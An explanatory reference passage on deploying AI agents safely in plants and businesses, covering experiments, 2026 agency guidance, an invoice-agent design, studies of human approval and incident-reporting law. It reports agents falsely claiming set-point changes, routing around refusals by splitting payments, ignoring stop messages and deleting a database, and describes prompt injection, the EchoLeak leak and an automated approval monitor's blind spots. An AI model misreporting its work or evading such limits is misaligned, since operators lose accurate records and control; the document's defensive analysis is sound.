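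An engineer who installs AI-generated code improves safety more by testing it than by reading it. The tests should include slow equipment, failed sensors and jobs that compete for the same machine.

### Testing agents that change set points

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes having the agent suggest an action and a separate program check it before it reaches the plant. Joo and Kim used this arrangement on their real plant. Their checking program allowed one set point per run, within a fixed range, and limited the size and number of changes.

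The agents had to bring either the humidity or the temperature into a target band, and succeeded in 12 of 14 runs. The checking program refused 25 of their 61 commands. In 15 cases the agent had tried to change the wrong set point, in nine it had reached the limit on total changes, and in one the step was too large. The researchers had not told the agents which set point they could use, so the agents had to find out from the refusals. The 41% refusal rate is therefore not a measure of how many commands were dangerous. Still, without the checking program, the refused commands would have gone to the plant's controllers.

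In at least four of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had not made. In one, the agent issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back from the plant. It saw twice that the set point had not moved, and blamed the plant. An operator who relied on these messages would have believed that the agent was dealing with the temperature. Joo and Kim conclude that the checking program's log should be the official record.

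In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested agents in a simulated plant that makes the solvent acetone, because the faults they studied would be too risky to create in a real plant. The simulated plant had 11 safety functions that the agent could not change. They ran 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps, leaks and stuck valves. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. When the agent's proposals were checked, three of the four models reduced this to between five and eight.

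The comparison may overstate the agents' benefit, because the runs without an agent had no human operator to start a spare pump. The simulation also paused while the agent worked. Some combinations of model and check averaged more than six minutes per decision, and one pump failure stopped the plant after about seven minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

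The checks made little difference for the three better models, which stopped the plant in seven to nine scenarios without them. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, stopped it in 13 scenarios without checks. That number fell to seven when a program with fixed rules checked the model's proposals and the records it had to submit with them, but rose to 15 when a second call to the same model did the checking.

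In a simulated plant, an unchecked agent made a leak from a drum worse by lowering the drum's target level, which caused the control system to drain even more liquid. The safety function stopped the plant 23 minutes into the simulation instead of 46. Changing a target level looks like an ordinary operating decision, so a rule against using language models for safety decisions might not have prevented this change.

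In four scenarios where condenser cooling failed, researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within safe limits. The right response then may be to call an operator or shut the plant down in an orderly way, but an agent judged only by production has little incentive to do either.

### How an agent can raise the risk when nothing fails

An agent can make an accident more likely without touching the safety functions, because it influences how often the plant needs them. If every failed shutdown leads to an accident, then

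*accidents per year = shutdowns needed per year × probability that a shutdown fails*

Suppose a reactor's protective shutdown system fails 0.5% of the times the plant needs it. Operators keep the reactor well below its temperature limit, and the plant needs a shutdown once in ten years. The company then introduces an agent that raises the temperature to increase production. Normal fluctuations now push it past the limit about once a year.

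| | Operators | Optimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns needed per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability that a shutdown fails | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Accidents per year | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Average time between accidents | 2,000 years | 200 years |

The risk is ten times higher, but the shutdown system is as reliable as before and the agent has broken no rule. The owner is unlikely to notice the increase from accidents alone. Over ten years, the chance of an accident rises from 0.5% to about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that the owner sees only higher production and a few successful shutdowns. The change is easier to see across an industry, because with 100 such plants the average time between accidents falls from 20 years to two.

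The agent may even be making the right choice given its objective. Vyas and Mercangöz assume that a plant stop costs $20,000. If running hotter earns more than that each year, an agent that maximises profit will run the plant hotter even if this causes one extra stop a year, unless its objective also includes the cost of a possible accident.

To get back to one accident in 2,000 years, the company could install a shutdown system that fails only 0.05% of the times it is needed, which would probably be expensive. It could also limit the set points the agent may choose, which would reduce the extra production. A program outside the agent should enforce the limit, as in Joo and Kim's plant.

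The warning sign is more shutdowns than expected. If a plant that expects one in ten years has three in three years, the probability of at least that many by chance is about 0.4%. Its managers should treat those shutdowns as evidence of higher risk, even though all three worked. An agent can also reduce shutdowns, as most did in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, so a company needs to compare the counts from before and after it introduces an agent.

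### What the lack of public incidents means

Very few publicly reported incidents involve AI agents in industrial plants. The joint guidance describes no real cases, and its worked example of predicting generator failures is fictional. The evidence on agents that adjust processes comes mainly from experiments like those above.

One likely reason is that few plants let agents act on their equipment, although the McKinsey figures for manufacturing don't show how many do. Interlocks and operators may also stop most mistakes before they cause harm.

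The lack of reported incidents may also reflect what companies record and publish. A company that loses an afternoon's production has little reason to tell anyone. If an agent uses an operator's login, an investigator may record a wrong set point as human error, much as Amazon attributed an outage to its engineer. CISA recommends giving AI systems their own identity in the logs.

A large explosion is hard to hide, though an agent's role in causing it might be easier to hide. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence that agents do not often cause disasters, but little evidence about smaller failures. It is also not evidence of a cover-up.

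It also cannot show that agents are safe. If 100 plants had each used an agent for a year without an accident, the statistical rule used for robots would give 95% confidence only that accidents happen less than once every 33 years per plant. The riskier reactor in the example, with one accident in 200 years, is well within that limit. Showing a rate below one in 2,000 years would take a combined 6,000 years of accident-free operation across all plants. Nobody publishes how many years of operation there have been.

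Near misses provide evidence much sooner than accidents do. Joo and Kim reported no accidents in their 14 runs, but the 25 refused commands and several false reports were enough to show what an agent on that plant had to be kept from doing. A company can collect the same information within weeks if it records all refused commands, shutdowns and cases where an operator overrules the agent.

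## The 2026 government guidance on limiting agents

Five months after the guidance for industrial plants, CISA and several of the same agencies published advice on AI agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is a joint document by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns agents based on language models.

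The agencies want companies to handle agents within their existing security rules, because an agent is also a program with accounts and network connections. They list more than 100 practices without ranking them, so a small company has to work out which ones matter most.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented example.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
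|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is weak from the start | A support agent relies on an old permission check, and an intruder gets from there to the agents for billing and refunds |
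| Behaviour | The agent does something nobody responsible intended | An unauthorised person asks a software-update agent to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result, and the next treats it as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs don't show which one made the mistake |

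In the purchasing example, the agent is what security specialists call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The payments also appear in the logs under the agent's name, so they look legitimate and the company takes longer to notice the problem.

The categories overlap. The deletion of PocketOS's database would fit at least three of them: privilege, design and behaviour.

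### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task is necessary, because dropping a report that nobody reads is safer than having an agent write it.

Elsewhere, the guidance advises companies to begin with low-risk tasks and expand gradually, which suggests that low-risk work is a starting point and not a permanent limit. Much of the document also covers high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, and that advice would be unnecessary if agents only did harmless work.

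The two positions are consistent if the risk depends on an agent's limits as well as its task. An agent that can pay a known supplier up to €200 is much less dangerous than one that can pay any amount into any account. But invoices contain bank details and contract prices, which many companies consider sensitive, so a cautious company could reasonably read the advice as ruling out an agent that pays invoices.

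### A design for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company goes ahead anyway, with an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day. Most of these actions read invoices, look up orders or update records, and some send emails or make payments. The agencies' main measures could work as follows, with illustrative amounts.

The agent gets its own identity instead of a clerk's login. It signs every request with a secret key, and the company's servers reject any key that is not on a list of approved agents. The logs then show whether the clerk or the agent acted, and the company can block the agent without blocking the clerk. The agencies also recommend separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent reads the invoices and passes a supplier number, an order number and an amount to an ordinary program, which makes the payment. Text planted in an invoice could still lead the agent to pass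 on a wrong amount, but the agent has no direct access to the bank.

When the agent starts on an invoice, a separate service gives it an access token that works for 15 minutes and only lets it read that supplier's orders and propose one payment. A stolen token would be useless the next day, whereas the one stolen from Cline apparently still worked three weeks later. The servers check the token at every request, because a single check at the start would leave old permissions in force. No token lets the agent change a supplier's bank details. A clerk does that after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

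The approval gate is in the payment program, outside the model. The program automatically pays invoices of up to €200 if they match the order and the delivery record. It holds everything else until a clerk approves the exact amount and account, so the clerk would see the €1,840 invoice from the first example in this reference. The agencies stress that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

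*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents tend to look for another route when someone denies them permission. An agent that cannot pay €1,000 might propose five payments of €200. The program therefore adds up all payments for the same order before it applies the limit. After three refusals in a row, it stops the agent and calls a clerk. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same rule for a coding agent.

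The payment program also writes the log and stores it where the agent has no write permission. If anyone asks the agent to delete log entries, a person reviews the request first. The agent's summary can't replace the log, because the agents that Joo and Kim tested in a real plant reported changes they had never made.

To allow rollback, the accounting system keeps earlier versions of every record. Staff practise restoring them because a company that has never restored anything doesn't know whether it can, as the lost season of the Swedish television show suggests. Restoring records does not bring back money already sent, so the program also holds each payment for some time before sending it to the bank.

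The stop control cancels the agent's key and freezes pending payments. It doesn't send the agent a message asking it to stop, because the agent might ignore it, as OpenClaw did while deleting a Meta director's email.

Finally, the company widens the agent's scope gradually. In the first month, the agent only proposes payments and a clerk makes them. The agent may then make payments of up to €50 by itself, and later up to €200. The company decides beforehand how many errors will move the agent back a step. By the statistical rule used for robots, 600 consecutive payments without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5%, provided that later invoices resemble the earlier ones. Invoices from a fraudster, or from a new supplier with an unusual format, don't meet that condition.

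### What the limits cost and what they cover

Approving all 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take a clerk 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, the work of two full-time employees. If the program sends only 2% of actions to the clerk, the clerk has 40 requests to review, which takes 20 minutes. Large payments, mismatched invoices and new suppliers all have to fit within those 40 requests. If they don't, the company needs to plan for more of the clerk's time or accept a limit above €200.

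The program also caps the payments that nobody approves at €2,000 an hour. If the agent goes wrong and someone notices after eight hours, then

*greatest loss = cap per hour × hours until detection = €2,000 × 8 = €16,000*

The cap has to apply to any period of 60 minutes. If it reset on the hour, a fault from 9:30 to 17:30 would fall into nine clock hours and could cost €18,000. All copies of the agent must share one cap, or two copies could lose twice as much. A fault that goes unnoticed from eight on Friday evening until eight on Monday morning lasts 60 hours and could cost €120,000, so the program should stop paying when nobody is at work.

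The holding period can reduce the loss much further. Few suppliers need their money within the hour, so the program can usually hold payments for longer. If it holds every payment for a full working day, staff who notice a fault within eight hours can cancel the payments before any money is lost.

Small losses can add up without ever reaching the cap. An agent that overpays by €150 a day stays far below the cap of €2,000 an hour, but the company loses €39,000 over a year of 260 working days. Regularly comparing payments with contracts would catch this, but a lower cap probably would not. The cap also doesn't apply to payments that the clerk approves, so if the clerk approves a forged invoice for €30,000, the company loses the full amount. A second approver for the largest payments would help, as long as both people read the invoice.

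Other harms don't involve a payment. The agent could mark 500 unpaid invoices as paid, and the company would find out when its suppliers stopped delivering. It could also send one supplier's prices to a competitor in a single email. These harms need their own limits, such as a maximum number of record changes per hour and a rule that the agent can email only registered addresses. Even with these limits, the agent could send a registered supplier the wrong document.

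### How carefully people approve requests

The design depends on a clerk who reads 40 requests a day and rejects the bad ones. There is little public data on how clerks handle such requests, but a fair amount on programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before running commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything, though people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

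In a more informative experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with an agent and at one point replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own company's data might do better.

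Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, called auto mode, which blocked 89.0% of them. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands in this test to 89.6%.

The check is a language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would mean eight false alarms a day for an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day.

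These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate unless that review is much more thorough than answering a prompt.

Independent research also suggests that people approve requests too easily. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, so developers who check the code carefully can still overlook what the agent does while writing it.

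Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more problems. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative, and the developers were describing their own habits.

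Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 the request lacked information the user needed, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A request to "run payment batch 7" would leave the clerk with the same problem, because the clerk needs to see the supplier, account and amount next to the original order.

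### Supervising a system that is usually right

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

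Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that watching is effective. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Dangerous actions don't appear among the five reasons Anthropic lists. The failed coding runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues analysed suggest that someone who only watches may also step in too late.

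Researchers studied the same problem in aircraft cockpits and control rooms long before language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises evidence that users of automated systems overlook problems the system fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors in experts as well as beginners, and training alone did not prevent them. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a similar pattern in office processes, where more automation improves routine work but makes people slower to notice and handle failures.

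A better agent therefore makes the clerk's job harder. If one request in 800 is bad, the clerk sees about one a month, after approving hundreds of good ones. The company could add a few fake invoices with known faults to the queue each week. This would show how many the clerk catches and make bad invoices common enough that the clerk keeps expecting them.

Sending the clerk more requests could make oversight less effective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests. More dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer every action than when it sent only some. This result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test real people, but the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

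An attacker could exploit this by sending dozens of odd but harmless invoices before the fraudulent one. If the queue holds more invoices than the clerk can handle, the payment program should therefore leave the rest until the next day, even if some suppliers are paid late.

The clerk also needs more options than approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it goes ahead. A clerk who can correct a wrong amount on the spot has less reason to approve it to keep the work moving.

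### Do the limits remove the benefit?

Each limit on an agent reduces the time it saves. An agent that needs a clerk's approval does nothing while the clerk is in a meeting. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests than those who don't, although the teams that choose it may have been more productive anyway. Strict limits can also lead people to remove them. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode partly because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks altogether.

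The usual reply is that an agent needs approval only for work that can't be reversed. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. It lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, because the developer can restore earlier versions, but it checks commands that could affect anything outside the project.

Irreversible actions may be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones, well within the clerk's 40 requests. However, about half of the tool calls came from software development, where actions are unusually easy to undo. The share is probably higher for an invoice agent because it sends emails and money. Anthropic also could not see everything its customers' systems did with the results.

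Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. A clerk can correct a wrong delivery address until the van leaves, and a wrong price until the customer pays. Reversible actions still need to be checked, but the check can happen later and cover many actions at once, as long as it happens before anyone relies on the results.

The reply is convincing for coding and bookkeeping. It is much weaker for an agent used mainly to negotiate with suppliers by email, because almost everything it does reaches someone outside the company. Approval would take up most of the time saved, and the company might be better off having the agent write drafts. The agencies accept this loss of time and advise companies to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods for agents mature.

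### How much evidence supports each measure

The agencies give no figures on how much any of their measures reduces harm, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The case for the guidance is strongest for limits that a server or a separate program enforces. Part of that case is logical, because an access token without payment permission cannot be used to make payments. Tests of programs that check an agent's output or commands also support these limits, although the tests were narrow and a badly written rule would have performed worse.

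Researchers have also tested how well human approval works, and the results are poor. This is a reason to use it sparingly and to test it, but not to abandon it, because a clerk may have information that no program has, such as that a supplier went bankrupt last week.

Several studies found agents that misreported their own work, which is good evidence that a company needs a log the agent cannot write to. But a log prevents little if nobody reads it. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

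The evidence for separate identities, tested rollback, stop controls and gradual widening is mostly expert judgement and individual cases. These measures are established practice for human staff and ordinary software, and cases where they were missing suggest they are sensible, but no published study seems to compare companies that use them for agents with companies that don't. A particular weakness of gradual widening is that good results at one stage may be a poor guide to the next, as the newsroom trial of Anthropic's shop agent showed.

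Agents that share a model or documents tend to make the same mistakes, which counts against the agencies' suggestion to have redundant agents validate each other's outputs. The payment program in the invoice example is a better second check because it compares each invoice with the company's order and delivery records. The comparison only works if the agent can't edit those records, so they have to come from staff or suppliers.

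## Which agent failures must be reported by law

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that requires a company to report its AI agent's failures. Reporting duties depend mainly on the result, such as an injury or a leak of personal data, and on the kind of organisation involved. Most apply equally whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent made the mistake.

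The table applies these duties to five events. It leaves out the EU AI Act, which adds a duty for a narrow group of AI systems.

| Event | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database | The company notifies the data protection authority within 72 hours if the data was about people and its loss puts them at risk. Larger companies in certain sectors also warn the cybersecurity authority within 24 hours if the disruption is severe. | A company with listed shares tells investors within four business days of deciding that the loss is material. Otherwise, usually nobody has to report. |
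| A cloud provider has an outage | The provider warns the cybersecurity authority within 24 hours if the outage is long or widespread enough. | Only a listed provider has to report, under the same condition as above. |
| An assistant leaks customer data | The company using it notifies the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely. | The company tells the people affected, and in some states a regulator, if the leak exposed certain types of personal data. Deadlines vary by state. |
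| An AI-driven robot injures a worker | The employer reports under national rules. In Germany, it has three days if the worker cannot work for more than three days. | The employer tells the workplace safety agency within 8 hours of a death, or 24 hours of a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. |
| An agent causes a plant shutdown | The plant's operator warns the cybersecurity authority within 24 hours if it belongs to a covered sector, the event counts as an IT incident and the disruption is severe. | Usually nobody. A pending federal rule may require some operators to report within 72 hours. |

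### Deleted databases

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes the accidental destruction or loss of data about people, even if no outsider sees it. The controller, the organisation that decides what the data is for, is responsible for notifying the authority. The 72-hour deadline starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach.

A European company in PocketOS's position would usually be a processor, because it stores customer records on behalf of car rental companies. It would have to tell those companies about the loss without undue delay, and each would then decide whether to notify the authority. Since the data came back after two days, they might reasonably conclude that the risk to their customers was low. If the database had held only product designs, the GDPR would not have applied.

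US state laws on data breaches generally require that someone obtained or accessed the data without permission, so a deletion alone doesn't trigger them. Separately, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that companies with listed shares must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

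The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces this rule, defines such an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" but accepts that it can be accidental. An agent's deletion of a database without permission could therefore qualify even if no intruder was involved. The company must report the incident only if it is material. Losing a database could be material for a small listed software firm but trivial for Amazon. A company without listed shares has no duty under this rule.

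### Cloud outages

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure, generally if they have at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. These organisations must report significant incidents to a national cybersecurity authority or response team. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* summarises the deadlines as an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

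NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that depend on IT systems. The definition does not require an attacker, so an agent that deletes a live environment causes an incident even if its credentials are valid.

A 2024 EU regulation requires cloud providers to report an incident if it makes a service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if it causes a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of the provider's annual turnover, whichever is lower. The Kiro incident reportedly lasted 13 hours, far over the time limit, but the EU rule did not apply because the incident affected mainland China. If it had happened in Europe, Amazon could still have argued that the service was not completely unavailable, since a tool for tracking spending is only one feature of a larger service.

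The United States has no comparable duty for cloud providers. Telephone companies there must report major outages to the Federal Communications Commission whatever the cause, but a cloud company whose outage disrupts just as many businesses usually only has to consider whether it must tell its investors.

### Leaked customer data

Under the GDPR, if a support agent emails one customer's medical details to another, the company that uses the agent normally has to notify the data protection authority. If the leak is likely to put people at high risk, the company must also tell them directly. These duties apply whether someone planted an instruction in an email or the agent picked the wrong address. The GDPR does not apply to a leak of contract prices if it contains no personal data.

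All 50 US states have breach laws, as Merken and Scarcella note, but these cover only certain types of personal information, typically including social security and bank account numbers. A company might not have to report a leaked list of names and orders under these laws. Healthcare and finance companies have additional federal duties.

These duties depend on the company noticing the leak. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot gave the employee no sign that data had left, so the 72-hour reporting deadline might never start for a company hit by such an attack. A company with good logs will discover, and have to report, more breaches than one that keeps none.

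Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that make software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. In both cases, companies must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notice.

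A vulnerability must be reported only if it has been exploited. Even if Copilot counted as a product under this law, Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak, because it knew of no attack that had used it. The unauthorised version of Cline's coding tool comes closer to a severe incident, since an intruder had used the official release to install other software on users' computers. But the law requires the manufacturer to report, not companies that merely used the tool.

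### Injured workers

An employer's duty to report an injury caused by a robot does not depend on how the robot was controlled. US employers must report a death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and an inpatient hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. A broken wrist treated without hospital admission need not be reported, but most employers must record it in their own files.

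In the EU, each country sets its own rules for accidents at work. German employers, for instance, report to their statutory accident insurer.

These rules are the strictest for any of the five events, but they were designed to record injuries rather than the behaviour of AI, so there is nothing to report if a robot swings through an empty walkway and injures no one.

The AI requirements due in EU machinery law by August 2028 should partly fill this gap. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that they must cover the reporting of serious incidents, a duty that the AI Act places mainly on the AI system's maker. Until then, the employer's accident report may be the only one automatically required after an injury.

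### Plant shutdowns

Suppose an agent sets the wrong temperature and the safety function shuts the plant down as intended, so nobody is hurt and no chemicals escape. A long interruption at a water company would probably count as a significant incident under NIS2. The directive also covers chemical manufacturers that are large enough, but a manufacturer could argue that it has no incident to report because its IT systems worked normally and carried out a bad decision. NIS2 was not written for that case, and countries may treat it differently.

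In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in 2024, missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Operators can check whether the rule has taken effect before relying on these deadlines.

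The rule may not cover many agent failures, because the law describes an incident as something that endangers data or systems "without lawful authority". That phrase fits an intruder better than a company's own agent using the permissions it was given.

Some sectors, such as electricity and nuclear power, have their own rules for reporting disruptions, and a chemical release can trigger other reporting requirements. But an ordinary factory that shuts down safely usually doesn't have to notify anyone. Authorities would therefore miss an unusual number of such shutdowns, which is one of the earliest signs that an agent is making a plant more dangerous.

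### The AI Act's definition of a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act is written specifically for AI systems. It requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the body that supervises products on the market, in the country where the incident happened. The amended law, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

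- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report an incident as soon as it has established that the AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the outcome of the incident.

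| Outcome | Latest report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The first report may be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis. According to the European Commission, such alterations include changes to log files and configurations.

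A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the developer's reporting duties. A deployer must also stop using a system and notify the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use could endanger people. This is one of the few duties that can apply before any harm occurs.

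A company that developed both the model and the system built on it generally reports to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. Systems for critical infrastructure and regulated products are among the exceptions.

### Why most agents fall outside Article 73

A typical coding, purchasing or customer-service agent is not high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in water or electricity supply. An agent like Luna, which hired staff for a shop in San Francisco, would probably count as high-risk in Europe because it selected workers. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing such an agent as a whole, so its developer could not avoid the rules by arguing that some of its steps are minor.

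A deployer can also legally become the developer. Osborne Clarke's text applies the developer's obligations to anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that sets up a general office agent to choose job applicants might therefore have to report serious incidents itself.

Even for high-risk systems, the draft guidance sets high thresholds. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €2,000 for a €40,000 machine. This test doesn't work well for a reservation database, which has no purchase price. Losing records can count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but only if the records are essential and nobody can reliably restore them.

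The draft also excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. That would give developers a reason to describe a failure as user error, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage. Developers should find this harder to argue when the error was foreseeable, and giving an agent too many permissions is a common error.

The draft seems inconsistent on critical infrastructure. One passage says that a developer should treat a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident if the disruption is irreversible. A later passage says that incidents involving AI systems in this sector must be reported under the AI Act only if they breach fundamental rights, because NIS2 already covers the rest. But NIS2 puts the reporting duty on the water or power company, so on the second reading the developer of a faulty agent might not have to report anything.

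*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other until prices rose without any agreement to raise them. The draft's test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and several systems can meet that test at once. But each developer may see only its own system and not realise that it contributed to the harm.

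### When Article 73 starts to matter

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The deployer's duties start on the same dates. The EU set these later dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the introduction to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

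Older systems may stay outside the rules for longer. A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same design under a grace period, which ends for that system when its design changes significantly. Agents change often, but it is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model, for example, would always count as a significant change.

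The Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early October. Spain's AI supervisor has issued its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

### Laws for the largest developers

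A few newer laws focus on the companies that train the most powerful models. A separate article of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

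California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model, if that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish how they assess such risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella.

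New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. Neither New York's law nor California's requires a company to report incidents merely because it uses an agent built on a large developer's model. The deletion of PocketOS's database would not have met California's definition of a reportable incident, even though a model from one of the largest developers deleted it.

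### Losses that nobody has to report

A furniture maker with 200 employees could have no duty to report to an authority in the EU or, in similar circumstances, the United States if its purchasing agent ordered €400,000 worth of the wrong timber and then deleted the production schedule. In this example, no one is injured and the failure involves no personal data or intruder. NIS2 does not cover furniture making, the agent is not high-risk and the company has no listed shares. The company's bank or insurer might have a contractual right to know about the failure, but they would not normally tell other companies that use the same agent.

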